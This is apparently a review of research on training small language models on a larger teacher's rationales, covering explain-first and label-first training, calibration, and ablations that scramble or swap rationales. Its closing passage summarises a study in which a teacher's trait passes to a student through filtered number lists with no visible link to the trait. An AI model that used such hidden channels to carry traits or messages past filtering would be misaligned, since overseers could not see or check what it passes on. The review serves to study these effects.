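Explanations helped more when there were fewer labeled examples. The table gives T5-base's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

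| Training examples | CommonsenseQA, labels only | CommonsenseQA, with explanations | OpenBookQA, labels only | OpenBookQA, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 28.3 | 32.9 |
| 400 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 37.8 | 43.7 |
| All (9,741 and 4,957) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 60.7 |

With 50 examples, the best α was 0.1 on both datasets, so the explanation loss counted nine times as much as the label loss. With 400 examples, the best α was 0.6 on CommonsenseQA and 0.2 on OpenBookQA. These values were tuned on development sets of 1,221 and 500 labeled questions, which someone with only 50 labeled examples wouldn't have.

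Li and colleagues also report that a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with explanations beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA by 9.5 points (82.5% against 73.0%). Explanations account for only 0.7 points of that lead, since the same T5 scored 81.8% without them. GPT-3 itself scored 73.7% on this dataset when it reasoned first and 80.6% when it answered directly, so there was little reason to expect large gains from reasoning on this task.

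At about the same time, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues also tried explain-first training. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, they fine-tuned students on a larger teacher's chains of thought and found that the students improved at arithmetic and commonsense reasoning.

### Fewer labels and smaller models

Hsieh and colleagues made the weighted sum popular in 2023. Their teacher was Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and their students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Besides e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, they used ANLI, which contains inference questions that people wrote to trip up models, and SVAMP, which contains arithmetic word problems. T5-base's accuracy with the full datasets was as follows:

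| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Explain-first, PaLM's rationales | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-NeoX's rationales | 89.12 | 48.15 | 63.25 | 63.00 |
| Weighted sum, PaLM's rationales | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

With the same PaLM rationales, the weighted sum beat explain-first training on all four datasets. Explain-first training was slightly worse than using labels alone on two of them, which fits Wang and colleagues' result with GPT-NeoX's rationales. The label's low weight and the student's own faulty rationales could both explain explain-first training's weaker results, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

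Rationales saved more labeled data than the gains in accuracy might suggest. With rationales and only 12.5% of e-SNLI, 25% of ANLI, 75% of CommonsenseQA or 80% of SVAMP, T5-base outperformed the same model trained on labels alone from the full dataset. This reduces human labeling, but PaLM still has to write a rationale for each example used.

Some students also beat PaLM when it reasoned from a few worked examples. The smallest student to do so had 220 million parameters on e-SNLI, 770 million on ANLI and SVAMP, and 11 billion on CommonsenseQA. On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter student needed only 80% of the training data to beat PaLM.

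Hsieh and colleagues also trained students on PaLM's own answers instead of human labels. The 11-billion-parameter student beat PaLM on three of the four datasets. It fell short on SVAMP, which has only about 800 examples, but adding unlabeled problems from another dataset closed the gap.

Smaller students gained less in later experiments. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation*, used Hsieh and colleagues' code and settings to train T5-small, which has 60 million parameters. The weighted sum added 1.8 points on ANLI, compared with 6.0 for T5-base, and 0.3 to 0.5 points on the other three datasets. With Flan-T5-small, already trained on many instruction-following tasks, the gains ranged from 0 to 0.9 points. Lists of five important words from the question worked about as well as PaLM's rationales, so it is unclear what the student was learning from the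 rationales.

The weighted sum remains in use. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation* (2026) builds on the same two tasks and also trains the student to match the teacher's attention. But a weighted loss doesn't guarantee a gain. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on rationales and found that only one consistently beat training on labels alone, and that the label loss needs a high weight. Li and colleagues' low values of α are consistent with this because they were best when there were few labels to learn from.

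### Eighteen tasks under the same training

Zhu and colleagues ran the broadest test of explain-first training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 18 datasets, once with rationales before the labels and once with labels alone. The datasets cover mathematics, commonsense questions, sentiment and topic classification, paraphrase detection, natural language inference, word meanings and pronoun resolution.

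GPT-3.5 made up to ten attempts per question to write a rationale without access to the gold label, and the researchers kept only rationales that reached the right answer. They collected 20,000 training examples for each dataset. At test time, the student generated ten answers to each question, and the most frequent one was its prediction.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, but by only 0.2 on CR, a set of product reviews. Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics sets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, and by less on two sets of school science questions.

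One of the four mathematics sets was SVAMP, where explain-first training had improved Hsieh and colleagues' T5-base by less than half a point. The two studies' students differ greatly in size, and their labels also differ. Hsieh and colleagues used expressions as labels, such as (11 × 15) − 16 for a problem about carpet, so even a student trained only on labels could write out the calculation. Zhu and colleagues' label-only student had to produce the final number directly.

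The mathematics gains may also come partly from how the researchers reached 20,000 examples. For small datasets, they went through the questions repeatedly and collected several rationales for each, or about 25 per problem for a set of 800. If the label-only student trained on the same list with the rationales removed, it saw each question-label pair about 25 times per pass, which encourages memorization. This could explain some of its poor performance, but probably not a 40-point gap.

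The direction of the results largely stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues tried three other students, two other rationale writers, prompts written by two other people, and training on several tasks at once. In every setup, performance improved on some tasks and fell on others. A search over learning rates and training lengths left the gain on GSM8K unchanged but cut the drop on QQP from 9.2 points to 4.7, so poor settings may account for about half of that drop.

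### Why a rationale can lower accuracy

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the rationales caused the losses by replacing each rationale with meaningless placeholder tokens. They used 32 to 55 placeholders per example on three of the classification tasks. Accuracy returned to about the level of the label-only student. The student still had to produce extra tokens before the label, so neither the format nor the additional computation caused the losses.

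They also read 100 cases in which the explain-first student was wrong and the label-only student was right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and only restated the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the rationale in just two, so the student was mostly following bad rationales.

Some of these errors seem to come from a dataset's labeling rules rather than from poor reasoning. For example, one news item reported that Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The student wrote that the story concerned a company's decisions and chose "business", but the gold label was "science and technology". Both labels are defensible, and a student trained only on labels can learn which one the dataset uses for such stories. Writing a rationale about the story's meaning may instead lead the student to the other label.

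### Does it make the student's confidence more reliable?

Users can't tell from accuracy which answers to trust. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed, so if seven of the ten were the same, the confidence in that answer was 0.7.

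Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|

*N* is the number of predictions, |*Bₘ*| is the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with confidence 0.6 and gets 55% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, where 0 is a perfect score.

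Explain-first training gave a lower ECE than label-only training on 12 of the 18 tasks. These are the five with the largest improvements:

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, answer only | 0.180 | 0.215 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.057 |
| Before fine-tuning, rationale first | 0.082 | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| Trained on labels only | 0.581 | 0.612 | 0.501 | 0.525 | 0.313 |
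| Explain-first training | 0.037 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.096 |

Training on labels alone made the model badly overconfident, and training it to explain before answering avoided this. Zhu and colleagues suggest that once a label-only student gets its training questions right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more certain of the labels. When the student also learns to write rationales, much of the loss depends on the rationale tokens.

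Across the 18 tasks, gains in accuracy and improvements in ECE had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that task difficulty drives both, but much of the correlation follows from the definition of ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a 50-point rise in accuracy lowers ECE by 50 points unless confidence also changes. The four mathematics sets, with their very large gains, also strongly influence any correlation across 18 points.

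There does seem to be a modest benefit beyond this. The fitted line is

improvement in ECE = 0.748 × gain in accuracy + 0.046

with both gains as fractions. At zero gain in accuracy, ECE still improves by 0.046, and on this line it gets worse only if accuracy falls by more than about 6 points. That explains how calibration could improve on more tasks than accuracy did.

The benefit may also depend on how one measures confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) prompted models that read both images and text, without training them on rationales. When confidence came from agreement between samples, reasoning before answering improved ECE in all 16 comparisons. When it came from the probability the model assigned to its answer, reasoning usually made ECE worse, in one case raising it from 0.047 to 0.200. A system designed to save compute would be more likely to use the probability, which requires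 one answer instead of ten.

### Is difficulty the reason?

Zhu and colleagues argue that rationales help on hard tasks and distract the student on easy ones. They tried three measures of difficulty:

- The average length of GPT-3.5's rationales for a task had no correlation with the accuracy gain (0.001). Zhu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's training distorted the lengths.
- The average length of rationales from LLaMA-2, before any fine-tuning, had a correlation of 0.71 with the gain. To avoid steering the lengths, the researchers gave LLaMA-2 worked examples only from other tasks.
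- The label-only student's accuracy had the strongest relationship, at 0.93. Tasks on which that student did badly gained the most.

The strongest result is the least informative because a low label-only score raises the gain by definition: the gain is explain-first accuracy minus label-only accuracy. The length of LLaMA-2's rationales is a fairer measure, and it explains about half of the variation in gain between tasks.

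Zhu and colleagues also didn't test difficulty separately from the number of steps an answer requires, and the number of steps fits their results at least as well. Arithmetic problems are hard for a label-only student because it has to combine several calculations without writing them down. A classification task can be just as hard because its labels are ambiguous or depend on unstated rules, and writing more text won't help with that.

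### Classification with newer models

Newer students can still do worse with rationales than with labels alone. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B to estimate a patient's risk of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. It measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The average across many training settings was 0.734 for labels alone, 0.604 for free-form rationales before the prediction and 0.592 for stepwise ones. The best rationale setting scored 0.698, below the median label-only setting at 0.755, so an unlucky choice of settings can't explain the result. The newer Qwen3-8B did no better than Qwen2.5-7B.

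In other papers, the results depend on the student. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), which covers questions about monitoring industrial equipment, removing the rationales from training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 to predict which research ideas would succeed. The version trained on labels alone reached 63.4% accuracy. Four versions that reasoned before answering scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, two above the label-only version and two below. But all four were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers.

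Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most careful comparison in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* They trained four small models to judge whether an image persuasively conveys a message such as "Do not smoke". For each student, a larger model from the same family wrote the rationales, with the gold label in the prompt. They used seven prompts to get different kinds of rationale, such as rationales about the whole scene or single objects, with or without evidence against the label.

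The training set had 823 images and the test set 206, with different messages in each. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images, over five runs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Student | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, rationale first | Trained on labels, answer only | Trained on labels, rationale first | Explain-first training |
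|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 61.9 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2 | 56.9 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 55.2 | 72.1 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 72.5 |

Explain-first training did about as well as training on labels. Its gains for Phi and Gemma were barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.038 and 0.042), and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing four student models. So rationales need not lower classification accuracy, but there is little evidence here that they raise it.

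The explain-first students also needed a lot of text to match the label-only students. They trained on seven rationales per image, or about 5,700 examples, compared with 823 for the label-only students. In separate runs with 1,520 rationales covering the same range of types, Qwen and Gemma still matched their label-only scores, but Phi and LLaVA fell below theirs by 2.8 and 4.3 points. Qwen and Phi also scored below their label-only averages when trained on any single one of the seven kinds of rationale, so variety may have helped prevent a loss.

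### Keeping the ability to explain

A student trained only on labels may lose the ability to explain its answers. When Lee, Kim and colleagues asked their label-only students to reason before answering, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points, and LLaVA skipped the rationale in 86% of cases. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on tabular prediction, reports the same problem. Its label-only students were sometimes competitive in accuracy, but they often gave no explanation when asked, and the explanations they did write were shallow. On OkCupid dating data, asking the trained Gemma 3-12B to explain lowered its macro F1 to 49.0, below its score before training.

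Even a fairly small student trained on rationales can still explain its answers. Li and colleagues asked three people to compare their 3-billion-parameter T5's explanations with GPT-3's for 100 CommonsenseQA questions that both models had answered correctly. The raters preferred GPT-3's explanations in 42% of cases and T5's in 14%, and the rest were ties.

Explanations that read well may still contain errors, and distillation can add more errors even as it improves the answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the reasoning steps of a medical model before and after it trained on a teacher's reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of steps judged wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps the checker was unsure about.

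## What in a rationale does the small model learn from?

A rationale could help a small model, the student, through its reasoning steps, its words relevant to the question, the extra tokens it provides to process, or the habits of wording particular to the model that wrote it. Researchers test these separately by damaging one, keeping the rest, and training a student on the result. On commonsense questions, a student that writes the label before the rationale gains almost as much from a scrambled rationale as from an intact one, which suggests that it learns mainly from the words. The words still have to be relevant to the question, and their order seems to matter more in mathematics.

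### Five explanations

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when someone tampers with the rationales:

- The student learns valid steps of reasoning that it can apply to new questions. Rationales with wrong steps or scrambled words then shouldn't help.
- The student learns which words connect a question to its label. "Strength", for example, connects a question about pitching a baseball to the answer "bodybuilder". Order and grammar then shouldn't matter, as long as the words come from a rationale for the same question.
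- The student benefits from extra computation. Every token before the label gives it another pass through the network, so meaningless filler should help as much as reasoning does. This can only work if the rationale comes before the label.
- The extra text acts as general regularization, meaning that it keeps the student from fitting the quirks of a limited set of labels. Another question's rationale should then help about as much as the right one.
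- The text contains statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, and a student that imitates the text moves toward the teacher, whatever the text is about. The benefit should then depend on how similar the two models are.

More than one of these can be true at once, and the mix may differ between tasks.

### Scrambling the words

Wadhwa and colleagues gave Mistral-7B three sets of multiple-choice questions with their gold labels and had it write a rationale for each question. They trained three students with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters on the rationales and labels, placing the rationale either before or after the label. They repeated the training with the words of each rationale shuffled. Each cell gives the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, in that order.

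| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 63.11 / 67.77 / 68.53 | 60.20 / 56.81 / 58.15 | 59.05 / 76.82 / 73.39 |
| Explain-first | 67.20 / 70.83 / 70.61 | 69.71 / 63.49 / 65.85 | 66.27 / 79.99 / 74.90 |
| Label-first | 70.92 / 72.56 / 72.64 | 70.26 / 72.49 / 68.93 | 71.04 / 81.36 / 78.16 |
| Explain-first, shuffled | 34.56 / 19.37 / 25.80 | 41.64 / 38.81 / 35.17 | 32.88 / 45.28 / 20.52 |
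| Label-first, shuffled | 69.56 / 72.19 / 71.13 | 70.15 / 69.51 / 67.28 | 70.56 / 81.01 / 76.50 |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 63.11% without rationales to 67.20% with explain-first training and 70.92% with label-first training. Label-first training did better in all nine combinations of student and dataset. Label-first students produce the label before any reasoning, so extra computation can't explain their gain.

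Shuffling the words in the rationales hardly hurt the label-first students. GPT-2 still scored 69.56% on CommonsenseQA. Averaged over the nine combinations, label-first training added 8.3 points, and shuffling reduced that gain by 1.2. Wadhwa and colleagues describe this as nearly no effect, but accuracy fell in all nine cases, so coherent word order probably contributes a little.

Shuffling sharply lowered the scores of the explain-first students. GPT-2 fell to 34.56% on CommonsenseQA, far below its score without rationales. Gemma-2B scored 20.52% on QuaRel, where each question has two choices and guessing would score about 50%. Many of its outputs probably contained no usable answer, so scores this low don't establish that a student that explains first needs coherent reasoning.

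The explain-first results are weak evidence about reasoning that comes before the answer. All six worked examples in the prompts for Mistral begin with "The answer is", a letter and "because", so most of the rationales probably do too. Even under explain-first training, a student trained on them would write its answer as the fourth word and its reasons afterward. The results therefore don't conflict with the large gains in arithmetic that Zhu and colleagues got from explain-first training.

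Wadhwa and colleagues also looked at how early the label emerges inside GPT-2 XL, which processes each token through 48 successive layers. They converted the activity at intermediate layers into predictions, as though the network ended there. On questions that all versions answered correctly, the label-first student usually gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The explain-first student took until layer 39, and the student trained without rationales took until layer 44. This fits the idea that the rationales changed how the model processes the question itself, though greater confidence at an early layer doesn't show what the model learned.

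### Removing words and adding filler

In a second test, Wadhwa and colleagues replaced a random share of each rationale's words with mask tokens. Masking up to about 20% of the words made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the label. Beyond 40%, the performance of explain-first students fell quickly, and at 60% they did worse than students trained without rationales. Label-first students kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the words were masked, then matched the students trained without rationales.

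The explain-first students trained on heavily masked text often wrote long runs of mask tokens, sometimes until they hit the output limit. The QuaRel scores suggest the same kind of failure for shuffled text. A student that must write a rationale before its label can fail because the training text is hard to imitate or leads it to repeat itself, whether or not the reasoning in that text was useful.

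To test the effect of extra computation directly, the researchers trained GPT-2 with a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the label. Accuracy improved, sometimes substantially, but leveled off at about 11 tokens and then declined. It never matched the accuracy of explain-first training with real rationales. Extra computation may therefore account for part of the explain-first gain on these questions. Zhu and colleagues' placeholder tokens only brought their classification student back to about its label-only accuracy.

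### Fifteen words are enough

If a label-first student can do without word order and about half the words, it may need only a few important ones. To find them, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, which RORA also uses to find leaking words. They estimated how much each word of a rationale contributed to the label in a GPT-2 model trained to write the rationale before the label. They then kept the top 15 tokens of each rationale, out of an average of 36, and put them after the label.

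For a question asking whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the result was "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". The table gives the accuracy of the same three students with different sets of words after the label.

| Words after the label | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 key tokens | 71.30 / 74.82 / 73.85 | 74.86 / 71.54 / 68.13 | 71.26 / 82.69 / 79.03 |
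| 15 key tokens, shuffled | 71.24 / 74.18 / 72.93 | 74.99 / 71.28 / 67.30 | 71.47 / 81.84 / 78.94 |
| Up to 15 words chosen by people | – | – | 67.06 / 78.44 / 74.77 |
| 15 words similar to the label | 63.81 / 67.94 / 69.10 | 60.02 / 56.22 / 58.86 | 59.90 / 75.49 / 72.12 |

The key tokens beat whole rationales in seven of nine cases, and by an average of one point across all nine. Shuffling the key tokens also made little difference.

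Crowd workers also marked the words they thought were necessary to answer about 2,000 QuaRel questions. Their choices helped less, giving GPT-2 about two thirds of the gain from full rationales and the other two students about a third. The workers missed 41% of the key tokens that the gradient method selected, so the words that help a student only partly overlap with the ones people consider important.

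The last row is the most informative control. Its words came from Word2Vec, an older system that rates words as similar if they occur in similar contexts. They relate to the label but not specifically to the question, and they brought no consistent gain. Extra text related to the right answer is therefore not enough, which counts against the ideas that rationales help only through general regularization or by giving the student more words like the label.

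The experiment doesn't show that these 15 tokens are special, because it has no control with 15 random tokens from the same rationale. The masking test comes close to such a control. Masking 60% of an average rationale leaves about 15 tokens, and label-first students still gained something from those. Having enough words from the right rationale may matter more than having the most important ones. For very small students, the gain may not depend on the rationale at all, since words from the question did about as well in Ballout and colleagues' experiment.

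### Giving an example the wrong rationale

*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* tests whether a rationale has to belong to its example. Xu and colleagues gave each student two output heads on the same network. The classification head reads the network's internal state at the last token of the question and scores each possible label. The reasoning head predicts each next token in a sequence of the question, the teacher's rationale and the gold label. The training loss is a weighted sum of the two heads' losses, like Hsieh and colleagues', but the reasoning loss is averaged over the whole sequence instead of the rationale alone. The two losses had equal weight for three of the four students. For the other, the reasoning loss had half the weight of the classification loss.

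The classification head reads a position before the rationale begins, so, as in label-first training, the rationale can affect the label only by changing the student's parameters during training. After training, the student answers using the classification head alone. The models answered 96 to 142 times as many questions per second this way as they did when they wrote out their reasoning.

Xu and colleagues then changed the text that the reasoning head trains on. In one control, "ShuffleReasoning", they assigned each rationale, with its words still in order, to a different example. The table shows average scores over the seven SuperGLUE tasks.

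| Text after the question in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning head | 86.29 | 77.34 |
| Correct label only | 85.99 | 78.44 |
| Own rationale and correct label | 87.52 | 81.57 |
| Another example's rationale, correct label | 82.54 | 65.06 |
| Wrong rationale and wrong label | 45.09 | 44.64 |

In the second row, the reasoning head trains on the question and label without a rationale. This changed the averages by −0.3 and +1.1 points compared with having no reasoning head. If the benefit came from language modeling as a general regularizer, this setup should produce most of it. Adding the right rationales raised the averages by a further 1.5 and 3.1 points.

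Training on the wrong rationales hurt much more than training without any. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average fell from 81.57 to 65.06, but about 13 of those 16.5 points come from two tasks. On MultiRC, a reading task in which a question can have several correct answers, the student got almost no questions completely right, so that run may have failed. On the other five tasks, the average fell from 83.9 to 78.9. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 5 points overall, mostly on one task, CB. These are single runs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

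Xu and colleagues say wrong rationales do the most harm on tasks about entailment and cause and effect, naming CB, COPA and RTE. Their scores support this only for CB. On COPA and RTE, Llama-3.2-3B did about as well with the wrong rationales as with the right ones.

This result and Wadhwa and colleagues' both fit the explanation that students learn which words connect a question to its label. Shuffling the words within a rationale was almost harmless, and it keeps those words with their question. The student that trains on the baseball question still sees "bodybuilders", "strength" and "throw" next to it, and can learn that they go together. Shuffling rationales between questions was more harmful. The student might then see "ink" and "absorb", from a question about fountain pens, next to the baseball question.

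Besides leaving out the right words, a wrong rationale often supports a different label, so the student trains on text that contradicts the label beside it. This may be why wrong rationales made the students worse, while Wadhwa and colleagues' label-like words neither helped nor hurt.

### Do the steps have to be correct?

A rationale can contain the right words and still be badly reasoned. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions that come with supporting text. They generated the reasoning from a two-step template so that a program could check it. The first step names the type of question, and the second quotes the facts needed to answer it.

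For example, one question is where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. In the correct trace, the relation between the two jobs is "during", and the quoted fact is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace has a different relation and quotes an irrelevant job. The final answer in the training data is correct in both cases.

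The students wrote the trace before the answer. They trained on CoTemp QA (questions about overlapping events), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (simple artificial stories). The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Dataset and student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
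| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.41 | 95.21 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.41 | 86.17 |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, and training without traces beat correct traces in five. On CoTemp QA, the two small students did best with incorrect traces, while the 8-billion-parameter student did worst with them. Bhambri and colleagues present the larger student's results as confirming their findings. The results do confirm that correct traces brought no gain on this dataset, but they reverse the order of correct and incorrect traces.

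The incorrect traces may not have worked as intended on two of the datasets. On CoTemp QA, students trained to quote the wrong facts still quoted the right ones 57% and 74% of the time, by the paper's measure. On MARCO, they quoted the right passage more often than students trained on correct traces. Either the wrong facts in the training data weren't always wrong or the scoring was too lenient. bAbI was the only dataset where the students quoted the right facts 0% of the time. There, the incorrect traces lowered one student's score by 8 points and made no real difference to the other's.

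The correct traces also leave out the hard part of the task, which is comparing dates to find overlapping jobs. The template gives the right job without that comparison. Even after training on correct traces, the two small students named the right relation less than half the time. So the study shows that a true statement before the answer doesn't guarantee a gain, but it is weaker evidence about steps that derive the answer.

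*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) instead used rationales that a large model wrote freely, and compared two ways of selecting them for training on questions about dates. A simple filter kept those that reached the right answer, while people kept only those with sound and relevant reasoning. The simple filter led to better students, by 5 to 11%. But it also kept more examples, so the comparison shows that a larger set with some bad reasoning can beat a smaller set without it, but not whether bad reasoning is as useful as good reasoning when the amounts are equal.

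### The traces that trained best were the hardest to read

Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a large model that writes long, conversational reasoning before it answers. They kept only the traces that led to a correct answer on CoTemp QA. For comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote a short summary and a separate explanation of each trace. The original R1 traces produced the most accurate student for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the correct template traces produced the least accurate students.

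One hundred paid participants, in four groups of 25, then rated the texts on a five-point scale. Each group read one type of text with the same five questions and answers. The R1 traces scored between 3.3 and 3.5 on being predictable, understandable and complete, and above 4.5 on mental effort and frustration. The template traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9 on the first three measures and below 2.9 on the other two. Summaries and explanations of the R1 traces were much easier to read than the originals.

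The traces that trained the best students were therefore the least interpretable to people. This doesn't mean that confusing text is good for students, because R1's traces are also much longer and include comparisons that the template omits. In one trace, R1 checks the dates of nine of a woman's employers against her time at a telephone company. A person finds this tedious and would rather see only the two that match. A student that has to do the comparison itself may learn more from a trace that includes every check, though the length alone could also help by giving it more computation before the answer.

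Students may also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when that length is needed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled students reproduced a teacher's long-winded style even on problems that needed less work. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) provides some evidence that students learn which parts of a trace matter. After Llama-3.2-3B trained on traces from a Qwen-based teacher, the two models agreed more on which sentences drew the most attention. Two measures of agreement rose by 11% and 24% on mathematics and by 6% and 35% on multiple-choice questions. The comparison did not include a student trained on scrambled traces, so some of that rise could come from familiarity with the format.

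### Mathematics depends more on intact steps

Arithmetic gives a better test of valid steps, because later calculations use earlier results. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems whose structure is known exactly, so a program can check every step. In one problem, the student must calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from the number of manatees in it and the number of organs in each manatee. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps every result between 0 and 22.

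The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch to write a trace and then the answer. The traces came from the program that generated the problems, so this isn't distillation from a large model, but it let the researchers control exactly how they corrupted the training text. In some versions, they shuffled the tokens in the first sentences of each trace as one block and left the rest intact. In another, they paired each problem with the trace from a different problem. The training problems had up to 15 operations.

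| Training trace | All problems up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Everything scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Another problem's trace | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

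Always answering zero would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero makes zero a common result. On the longest training problems, intact traces raised accuracy from 24.7% to 98.8%. Traces taken from a different problem gave slightly lower accuracy than no trace at every level, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' experiment, where wrong rationales hurt performance.

A completely scrambled trace was much worse than no trace, even though it contains all the relevant names and numbers. Order therefore matters here, though it doesn't for label-first students on commonsense questions. Part of the reason may again be that scrambled text is hard to produce. With 75% or more of the sentences scrambled, the models mostly failed to finish their answers on problems longer than those they had trained on.

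However, the steps don't have to be completely valid. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled (about 21% of the tokens, since the scrambling has to end at a sentence boundary), the model was as accurate as with intact traces, even on longer problems, even though every trace it wrote failed the program's check. The model could presumably still use the values in the scrambled block and then do the later calculations in order.

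These models always wrote the trace before the answer, so they are most comparable to Wadhwa and colleagues' explain-first students, which shuffling also ruined. The label-first students in that study avoided the problem because they never had to use the scrambled text. Testing label-first students on these arithmetic problems would show whether students can learn from scrambled steps when they don't have to write them before answering.

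### Why PINTO's distilled students lost accuracy

Wadhwa and colleagues found that rationales improved student models on CommonsenseQA whether they came before or after the label. In Wang and colleagues' PINTO experiments, however, T5-base lost 6.7 points with explain-first distillation and 2.9 points with label-first. The most likely reason for the difference is the information each teacher model had when it generated its rationales.

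Mistral-7B had the gold label in its prompt, so its rationales nearly always supported the right choice. GPT-NeoX, the teacher for the distilled students in the PINTO experiments, wrote a rationale before picking an answer, and about 62% of its rationales led to a wrong choice. If T5-base trained on these rationales with the gold labels, most of its examples paired a label with reasons for a different answer, much like the wrong rationales in Xu and colleagues' control. If it trained on GPT-NeoX's own answers, most of its labels were wrong. Either would make the student worse, and Tian and colleagues' student also lost accuracy when its weak teachers wrote rationales without being given the answer.

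A weak teacher alone doesn't explain the loss. With GPT-NeoX's rationales and the same T5-base student, Hsieh and colleagues gained about one point on CommonsenseQA. Their student learned labels and rationales as separate tasks, so it never had to draw a label from a bad rationale or write a rationale that continued from a conflicting label. The other student, GPT-2 XL, also has about seven times as many parameters as T5-base and may have more room to learn both tasks. An experiment with one student, one training order and GPT-NeoX's rationales written with and without the gold label would show how much each difference matters.

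### Can a student learn from traces that nobody can see?

The explanations so far concern what a rationale means. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before. They reported the same kind of transfer through code and written reasoning about mathematics, after filtering out signs of the trait.

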